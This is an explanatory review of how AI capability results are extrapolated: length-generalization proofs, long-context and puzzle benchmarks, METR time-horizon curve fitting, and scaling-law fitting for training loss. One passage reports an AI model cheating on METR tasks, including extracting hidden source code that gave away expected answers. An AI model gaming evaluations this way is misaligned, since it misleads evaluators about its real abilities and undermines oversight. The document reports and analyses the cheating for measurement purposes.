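Because computers round numbers, there can be a bound on how long test inputs need to be. For transformers that also round inside attention, Yang and colleagues prove a bound that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and they prove that no general bound can grow more slowly. For example, writing a million takes only 20 binary digits, but a string needs at least a million letters to distinguish the rule "at least a million a's" from always answering no. Each extra digit doubles the length required.

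Testing every string up to such a length would take a doubly exponential number of tests. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, prove that an exponential number is enough, both for C-RASP programs that correspond to these rounded transformers and for programs of depth one. If two such programs ever disagree, they disagree on some string with a short description, such as "a million a's, then one b", so a tester can skip all other strings.

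The rule "an even number of a's, and no more than 50" has a C-RASP program, so transformers should eventually learn it for all lengths, but in experiments they don't. Zetzsche and colleagues suggest that the experiments used far too few training strings, because the new upper limit on the number needed grows exponentially with the maximum number of a's. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because training may need fewer strings than the upper limit.

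Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider the length and number of training strings together. Their transformers round every number and receive no direct information about position. Such a transformer behaves like an automaton that can never return to a state it has left, just as the count of a's in a string never goes down. For a transformer that matches the correct rule on N random training strings of up to K letters, they prove that, with high probability,

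error on strings of any greater maximum length ≤ ρB/(N · a(K))

Here B depends on the sizes of the transformers and the required confidence, and ρ is s/(s − 1) for an alphabet of s letters. The factor a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K tries, where C is the length bound and each try succeeds with probability 1/s.

With two letters and C = 15, a(K) equals the chances in the table. Increasing the maximum length from 15 to 30 letters therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 19,000. Increasing it further would reduce that number by less than another factor of two, because more than half of the longest strings are already informative.

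They also trained ordinary small transformers on tasks such as checking whether all 15 letters of an alphabet appear in a string, then tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. As predicted, the models needed far fewer training strings when those strings were longer. The results exclude runs that did not fit their training data perfectly.

### What the idealised learners leave out

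The theorems assume that the learner fits its training examples perfectly, and that it picks the simplest solution that fits, samples at random from all that fit, or could pick any of them. Ordinary training instead adjusts a model's weights in small steps and may settle on a method that works only for short inputs. Yang and colleagues note that transformers in experiments have generalized from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, but always get worse at long enough lengths. These transformers were large enough to represent the correct rule, so the failures must come from training.

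Larger models don't necessarily generalize better to longer inputs. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers, but none could add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did produce models that could add 60-digit ones.

The theorems also cover simpler designs than those of most current language models. Huang and colleagues allow only one way of encoding each symbol's position in a transformer, and Henry and colleagues allow none. Henry and colleagues also say their bounds contain constants too large to give realistic numbers for particular models. A tester can use a length bound only if the correct rule belongs to the class the theorem covers.

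### Large models on longer inputs

For large language models, researchers instead measure how accuracy changes with length. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, although it accepts about 128,000. At 32,000 tokens, most of the other models were less than half as accurate as on short texts. Newer models may do better, but the maximum length a model accepts is a poor guide to how much text it can handle reliably.

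*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started a dispute about longer problems. The researchers gave four kinds of puzzle, at increasing sizes, to models that write out their reasoning before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as evidence of a fundamental limit.

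Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the tests were faulty. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the answer would be over 300,000 tokens long, but the models could write only about 64,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, because six or more pairs of people can't cross in a boat for three under the puzzle's rules, so every answer to them scored zero. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models wrote it correctly.

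Both objections are correct, but they don't explain all the failures. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and accuracy had already collapsed by then. Writing a program is also a different task from listing a thousand moves without a mistake. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, but the models still failed at around eight disks. On solvable river crossings, however, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The output limit explains only part of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi, while the worst river-crossing results came from unsolvable puzzles.

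Accuracy can collapse without a model suddenly losing an ability. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and practically none with 15. The same calculation applies to carries in addition.

Real errors are not independent, though. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a plan and all the information they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning before each answer reduced this effect. To predict success on a long puzzle from short ones, evaluators therefore need to measure accuracy per move at several lengths and check whether it falls.

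## Longer tasks than those tested: fitting success against task length

An evaluator can count the moves in a puzzle, but the steps in fixing a bug or training a classifier are harder to count. METR therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. No proven length bound covers such tasks, so claims about longer tasks depend on a curve fitted to shorter ones.

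### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe METR's method:

1. Write tasks that a program can grade. In one of the shortest, a person takes about three seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names. The longest take up to 30 hours.
2. Have skilled people attempt each task, and use the geometric mean of the successful times as its length. Times of one hour and four hours, for example, give a length of two hours.
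3. Run the model about eight times on each task, and mark each run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve to the success rate at length t: S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since S(h) = 1/2, and the slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 0.8, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.7. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic because it is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t.

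The lengths are themselves estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in a later version of the suite and used an expert's estimate instead. Leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter, especially the long ones, where often fewer than half of the people who tried succeeded.

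Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for the human participants in the same way and got only about 1.5 hours, although participants could spend up to eight hours on a task. Many gave up early, partly because the pay scheme rewarded moving on. A model with a two-hour horizon is therefore not simply equivalent to a person given two hours.

### The same horizon with different tails

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve based on the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far. The minutes are those a person would need, not the model's running time. If the hazard is constant, the chance of succeeding at a task of length t is S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h), and the horizon h is a half-life. We would expect this if a task were a chain of small steps and failing any step meant failing the task.

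Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task has about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of completing three tasks of that length in a row, so its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon.

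Ord fitted this curve to METR's results for six models and judged that it fitted about as well as the log-logistic curve, with one fewer number to estimate. This curve implies that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues report that they are four to six times shorter. They read both horizons off the fitted log-logistic curve, however, so the ratio partly reflects their choice of curve.

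A third option is the Weibull curve, S(t) = (1/2)^((t/h)^κ). Setting κ = 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, and a lower κ gives a hazard that falls as t increases. The table compares the three for a model with a two-hour horizon.

| Curve | Longest task with 99% success | Longest task with 80% success | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1.7 minutes | 39 minutes | 6% | 0.002% |
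| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 23 seconds | 21 minutes | 25% | 10% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6 seconds | 18 minutes | 20% | 3% |

All three curves agree at two hours. The constant-hazard curve predicts the highest success rate for shorter tasks and the lowest for longer ones. The log-logistic and Weibull curves differ by a factor of nearly four at both ends of the table, but they are so close between about 20 minutes and eight hours that an analyst with data only from that range could not choose between them.

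Measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time takes a very large number of short tasks and almost perfect graders. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of correct solutions, even a perfect model scores only 99%. Kwa and colleagues say they can't confidently measure horizons at success rates as high as 95%.

### Falling hazard or unequal tasks

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. New Weibull fits to METR's data had put κ below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and at about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail per minute as a task goes on, and that this decline is steeper for people. He called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because the log-logistic curve, which fitted slightly better than the Weibull, gave a 99% horizon twenty times as long.

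However, the hazard can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks of each length have a half-life of one hour, and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. The model then succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks, so the first hour reduces its success rate by 29%. Going from eight-hour to nine-hour tasks reduces the success rate by only 9% in relative terms, because nearly all the successes at those lengths are on tasks with the eight-hour half-life.

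Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved in November that nobody can rule it out using a single curve fitted across tasks. The proof is short when β = 1. Give each task its own constant hazard λ, and let the hazards vary between tasks with density h·e^(−hλ). The average success rate at length t is then

∫ e^(−λt) · h·e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

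This is exactly METR's curve with β = 1, even though no task has a falling hazard. Zhao shows that some mixture of constant hazards gives METR's curve for any β up to 1.

Tasks with a rising hazard could also produce the curve. Let k describe the hazard within a task as κ describes the Weibull curve across tasks, so that the hazard rises if k is above 1. If the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with every k from β upwards. A slope of 0.8 could therefore come from tasks whose hazard falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply, and measuring the curve more precisely would not distinguish between these cases.

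This ambiguity matters when predicting how lengthening a particular job would affect success, because the success rate on the suite's longer tasks depends on which tasks those are as well as on their length. It has little effect on predictions of average success for new tasks from the same source and within the tested range of lengths.

### Two runs of the same task

Suppose a model succeeds in half of its runs on two-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on every such task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. METR's results contain much of this second pattern. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous (all successes or all failures), compared with about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the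 task's length.

Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate k. Suppose the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the task's difficulty and s sets the time scale. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is also the chance that one run succeeds when t is multiplied by 2^(1/k). Averaged over tasks, two successes at length t are therefore as likely as one success at length 2^(1/k)·t.

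Two runs of a task both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long if the hazard is constant (k = 1), or only 1.4 times as long if k = 2. Under the log-logistic model in the table, two runs of a two-hour task would both succeed 36% of the time if k = 1 and 43% of the time if k = 2, although the single-run curve is the same.

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's run data. No model's 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1, so the repeated runs give no evidence that the hazard falls during a task. In the older release, which had 170 tasks, the intervals for the five strongest models lay entirely above 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. Zhao estimated k at about 3.3 for GPT-5, which makes two successes on a one-hour task as likely as one on a 74-minute task.

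Results from the newer release are less consistent. In the main analysis, the interval was above 1 for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people.

These results rest on assumptions that Zhao could not check with METR's data:

- Runs of the same task are independent. If a server fault affects several runs at once, they will agree more often, and k will look too high. Comparing different batches removes only the faults that runs in one batch share.
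- The mix of difficulties doesn't change with length, and METR's choice of which tasks to run more often didn't distort that mix.
- The average success curve is log-logistic.
- A two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour.

The last assumption is especially doubtful, because METR never tested the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, a k above 1 may mean only that difficulty for the model grows faster than the time a person needs, so the evidence for a rising hazard is tentative. The case against inferring a falling hazard from the curve is much stronger, because one alternative explanation that fits is enough to support it.

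### Making one task longer

An experiment can avoid the problem of unequal tasks by varying the length of a single task, as in the Tower of Hanoi tests. Sinha and colleagues used an even simpler task. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total.

Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns. Someone who extrapolated from the first turn would therefore have greatly overestimated how long the model could continue without a mistake.

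A model's own earlier mistakes caused part of the drop in accuracy, but length mattered too. When the researchers replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, accuracy was still lower on the 100th turn than on the first. So for models that answered directly, the hazard rose during the task.

Reasoning before answering also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

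These figures don't convert into hours of software work. Every step was the same kind of lookup and addition, and a run counted as a success only if it had no mistakes. In a software project, an agent can often run its code, notice an error and fix it. Zhao suggests giving agents longer and longer opening portions of the same realistic task, with repeated runs at each length. That would show directly how the hazard changes.

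### Where METR's suite runs out

Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Even if they were a random sample of such tasks and a model solved all five, the exact 95% interval for its success rate would run from 48% to 100%. Running each task more times would do little to narrow that interval.

Small changes in success on long tasks can also produce large changes in the horizon. Zhao estimates that β is about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. On a curve with that slope, raising success on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 70% moves the horizon from 16 hours to about 66 hours. With five tasks, one more success raises the success rate by 20 points.

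A time horizon beyond the longest tested tasks depends entirely on the fitted curve continuing in the same way, and the curve is somewhat irregular even within the tested range. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on task families left out of the fit. They found that difficulty for AI models hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the existing relation, which could become flat or steep again.

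Cheating adds a further problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
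| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate what the model could do if it followed the instructions, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

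The length of the longest test task also limits forecasts about later models. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the growth in time horizons, and their central estimate was that models would reach tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, in mid-2029. Even if that forecast is right, testers could not confirm it with a suite whose longest task takes a person 30 hours.

### From graded tasks to ordinary work

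METR's tasks need little background knowledge, and a program can grade them. They don't involve working with other people or agents, and few penalize a single mistake. To estimate how much these features matter, Kwa and colleagues scored each of the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

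For each extra point of messiness, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower than predicted from task length. Extending that line to a score of 12 would lower the success rate on an average task by about 71 points, which is impossible for any model that starts below 71%. The relationship therefore can't stay linear that far, and the suite has no tasks messy enough to measure where it changes. The slope may also be too steep, because the researchers chose factors they expected to cause trouble for models. Between 2023 and 2025, success rates rose about equally fast on the messier and cleaner tasks, which is some evidence that progress carries over to messier tasks, at least within the range tested.

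How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues took a few real issues from one of METR's code repositories and timed its maintainers and outside contractors on them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The models never completed it in about 30 runs.

The models' results on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If that holds generally, a two-hour horizon corresponds to about 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the code. This conversion is very rough because it is based on only four issues that both groups attempted.

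Estimated times can have a similar effect. For SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues used engineers' estimates of how long each fix would take someone familiar with the code. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes there, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks. Contractors tried four of the fixes estimated at under 15 minutes and typically took about 33 minutes.

Passing the automatic tests may also not be enough, as METR showed by having project maintainers review SWE-bench solutions. For a company that wants to use an agent on its own code, testing the agent on a sample of the company's finished jobs is a better guide than a horizon from METR's suite. The jobs would be timed on the company's staff, and the people who would have to accept the agent's work would grade it.

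Outside software, the time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to repeat its analysis on video-understanding tasks, which found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time predicts success poorly, a model with a four-hour horizon may fail many tasks that take a person five minutes and complete many that take days.

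## From small models to larger ones: predicting training loss

Before paying for a large training run, developers train much smaller models, fit a curve to their results, and extend it to the size they want. They usually predict training loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, measured on text kept out of the training data. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of about 14% would have a loss of about 2. Predicting which tasks a model with a given loss can do is a separate step.

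Predicting training loss requires assuming the shape of the curve, whereas for merge sort a proof established the shape and the programmer had to measure only one constant.

### The formula

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the usual formula in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss due to limited training text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

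*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates the five numbers from 240 of Hoffmann's training runs as E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53. Doubling only the parameters would lower this by about 0.08. Adding parameters alone could not bring it below 2.17, because the term for limited text would stay at 0.356.

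### Dividing up a compute budget

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is C = 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text. The best division follows from the formula:

1. Replace D with C/(6N), which gives L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β.
2. Set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so at the best size, a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as it lost from having less text.
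3. Solve for N and D. N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)).
4. Put these back into the formula. Both terms now shrink as the same power of C, so L − E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With the estimates above, N grows as C^0.51 and D as C^0.49, so parameters and text should grow at almost the same rate. The loss above the floor falls as C^−0.178, so ten times as much compute removes about a third of it. For a budget of 5.88 × 10^23 operations, the best choice is about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues had spent that budget on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

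### Fitting the formula to a ladder of models

The procedure works like this:

1. Choose a ladder of model sizes, each larger than the last by the same factor, with the same design and the same mix of training text.
2. Train each size on several amounts of text.
3. Tune each size by trying different learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings, and keep the lowest loss.
4. Fit the five numbers, leaving out the largest sizes.
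5. Predict the losses of the sizes left out and compare them with the measured ones. Check whether the errors drift in one direction as models grow, which would suggest that the curve has the wrong shape.
6. If the predictions are good enough, refit with all the sizes and extend the curve.

The second step matters because many developers use a fixed ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter. N and D then rise together, which makes the two terms hard to tell apart. If α and β were equal, the terms would merge into one, (A + B/20^α)/N^α, and we couldn't estimate A and B separately from any number of runs at that ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fits to runs at a single ratio. On runs at other ratios, the average R² (1 would be a perfect prediction) was 0.78 for Hoffmann's formula and 0.50 for an older one.

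For the fourth step, most researchers compare the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They use a penalty that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that one failed run can't dominate the fit. A program then improves thousands of starting guesses (4,500 in Hoffmann's version) step by step and keeps the best result.

Even fitting the coefficients can go wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the coefficients Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 didn't fit their own data well. The fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the value it was minimizing so small that the program stopped too early. The published confidence interval for the exponent of N, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used fewer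 than 500. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper also raised the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

The two sets of coefficients also show that a bad fit is hard to notice within the tested range. For a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the original coefficients (unrounded) and the new ones both predict a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla, which is more than four times the size of the largest models in the ladder, they predict 1.92 and 1.97, respectively. The original coefficients also imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used.

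### How small errors grow

Suppose a developer measures the loss at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and two curves fit the results about equally well. The first is 1.8 + 1.2x^−0.15 and the second is 1.5 + 1.5x^−0.1106, where x is the amount of compute.

| Compute (x) | First curve | Second curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.194 | 3.996 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.650 | 2.663 | 0.01 |
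| 100 | 2.401 | 2.401 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.226 | 2.199 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 2.101 | 2.042 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 2.013 | 1.920 | 0.09 |

Between 1 and 100 units, the curves never differ by more than about 0.013, so a little random variation between training runs would hide the difference. At 100,000 units they differ by 0.09. The first curve reaches a loss of 2.013 at 100,000 units and the second at about 16,000, so their forecasts of the compute needed for that loss differ by a factor of about six.

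More measurements between 1 and 100 units would do little to distinguish the curves, which differ by 0.027 at 1,000 units and by 0.06 at 10,000. In theory, a run at 0.01 units would distinguish them more easily and far more cheaply, since they differ there by 0.20. But if its loss matched neither curve, the developer couldn't tell whether the tiny model was badly tuned or too small for the formula to apply.

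Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for this problem in four real ladders from earlier research. For each one, they ran the standard fitting procedure and searched for other coefficients that fitted the data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the ladder. Reaching a given loss took between 14 and 146 times as much compute on the most pessimistic curve as on the most optimistic one, depending on the ladder.

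Some of that spread comes from the standard procedure missing the best fit. Its error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better fitting doesn't always solve the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the best possible fit that still disagreed by a factor of about 75. These are the extremes among good fits, so a typical forecast should be closer than that. One of the four ladders comes from the project behind the 2026 report *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*. That title is consistent with the spread, because a forecast can turn out to be right even when equally good fits to the same data would have been wrong.

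The prediction's error also depends on which small model's loss is wrong. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) works this out for the simple case in which the floor is known, so that the loss above it forms a straight line on logarithmic scales. The table applies the paper's formula to four model sizes, each twice the last, when the loss above the floor at one size is 1% too high.

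| Size with the error | Change in forecast for 268 million parameters | Change in forecast for 69 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | −1.1% | −3.5% |
| 8 million | −0.2% | −1.0% |
| 17 million | +0.7% | +1.5% |
| 34 million | +1.6% | +4.0% |

Poor tuning always makes the measured loss too high. If it affects mainly the smallest models, the curve looks too steep and the forecast for a large model is too optimistic. In practice the developer also has to estimate the floor, which makes the forecast even less certain.

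### Why the laws of 2020 and 2022 disagreed

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. By their law, a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much text. Under the 2022 law, both should grow tenfold. The older law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which had too many parameters for the amount of text they trained on. Chinchilla outperformed larger models that used a similar amount of compute.

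Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the discrepancy came from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and Kaplan and colleagues had not matched this decay to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested that explanation and several others in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They imitated Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on one of their two datasets.

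| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

(The imitation gave 0.84 instead of 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first got 0.88, then adjusted it for the effect of batch size.)

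The last layer turns a model's internal state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size, which is longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. The batch size was also fixed, at about half a million tokens per step, so the best-sized models for small compute budgets trained for only a few hundred steps. All three faults affected the smallest models most. The learning-rate decay that Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected made little difference, and the last set-up reached their exponent without any.

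*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes more of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. The 2020 study left out the embedding, a table that stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. By Pearce and Song's formula, the embedding adds about 4.7 million parameters to a model with a million others, but only about 47 million to a model with a billion others. A power law in total parameters is therefore not a power law in non-embedding parameters, except approximately over a short range.

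Pearce and Song tested how this would affect a fit by generating artificial losses from the 2022 formula, with the re-estimated coefficients, for models from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. When they left out the embedding parameters, as in 2020, the fitted exponent was 0.78, although the formula's exponent is 0.51. They also trained five real models with up to 4.6 million parameters and got exponents of 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 without the embedding parameters.

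The two studies differ on how much each cause contributed, partly because they used different model sizes and counted the embedding parameters differently, but both confirm the 2022 advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) adds that the main 2022 results hold under three readings of the models' parameter counts, which the original paper had reported inconsistently.

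### Hundreds of runs for tiny models

After this episode, many researchers concluded that small models were a poor basis for scaling laws. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey by Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer, lists the fitting method behind each of several dozen laws. Many of the papers presenting these laws did not report the details of the fit or check the law's predictions. According to Lourie and colleagues, the survey found that many laws were hard to reproduce and that laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

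Lourie and colleagues argue that the real problem is tuning. They fitted the formula to results from models of about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make decisions about the method, and kept the 268 million size for the final test. At each of the four smallest sizes they tried more than 800 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings. They trained on up to 32 tokens per parameter and measured the loss, in bits per character, at eight points during training. They then repeated the fit using only some of the combinations.

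| Combinations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Still too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | Visible law, but weak predictions for larger models |
| 256 | Accurate law |

With the full search, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.004 bits per character. (They left out the two shortest training lengths at each size, because these fitted the formula poorly.)

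The smallest models need so many runs because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries at the smaller size would all miss that range about 72% of the time. Lourie and colleagues also estimate how many independent directions in the space of settings affect the loss, and find that this number falls to one as models grow. In an idealised case without random noise, getting equally close to the best loss takes about 860 runs with three such directions, 100 with two and 14 with one.

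This is feasible because tiny models take little compute to train. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 combinations at each of the four fitting sizes takes about a third of the compute of the billion-parameter run.

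Other choices had less effect on whether a law was visible, but some greatly affected its accuracy. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run reduced the squared prediction error by 98%, although Porian and colleagues had found that it hardly changed the best division of compute. By contrast, six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable predictions of the loss. The importance of a detail therefore depends on whether the developer wants to predict the loss or choose the model's size.

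The test model was eight times as large as the largest one used for fitting and took about 64 times as much compute, so the results don't show that 34 million parameters are enough to predict the loss of a model with 70 billion. Lourie and colleagues warn against extrapolating much further. They fitted the law to several different sets of 128 runs at the four smallest sizes, and the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales. The estimates of the loss floor varied widely because none of the models had a loss close enough to the floor to determine its value.

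Assumptions about the loss floor can reverse a comparison between two designs. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that rescale their internal values before each processing step (pre-norm) with ones that do so afterwards (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at the sizes they trained. When they gave each design its own floor, the fitted curves eventually crossed and post-norm came out ahead. When they assumed a common floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They could not test this assumption with the small models, and they chose pre-norm partly because it was ahead where they had data.

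Lourie and colleagues' results are compatible with the survey's. The survey describes laws as researchers have usually fitted them, often with little tuning, while Lourie and colleagues show that a much more thorough search can make small models useful over a limited range. Their experiment covers one dataset and one family of models, so other groups still need to repeat it.

### What has to stay the same

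The forecast assumes that the large model will use the same data, training recipe and architecture as the models in the ladder. The recipe can include rules for changing the learning rate or batch size as models grow, but the developer must follow the same rules throughout. If the original source doesn't have enough text for the large run and the developer adds text from elsewhere, the old coefficients may no longer apply.

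The curve must also continue without a break. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a fitted power law summarises how models behave over some range without identifying the cause, and can fail when the data or the model's behaviour changes. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives an example where the problem was training on far more text per parameter than usual, rather than model size. The formula was "not flexible enough" to describe both the smaller and the larger models.

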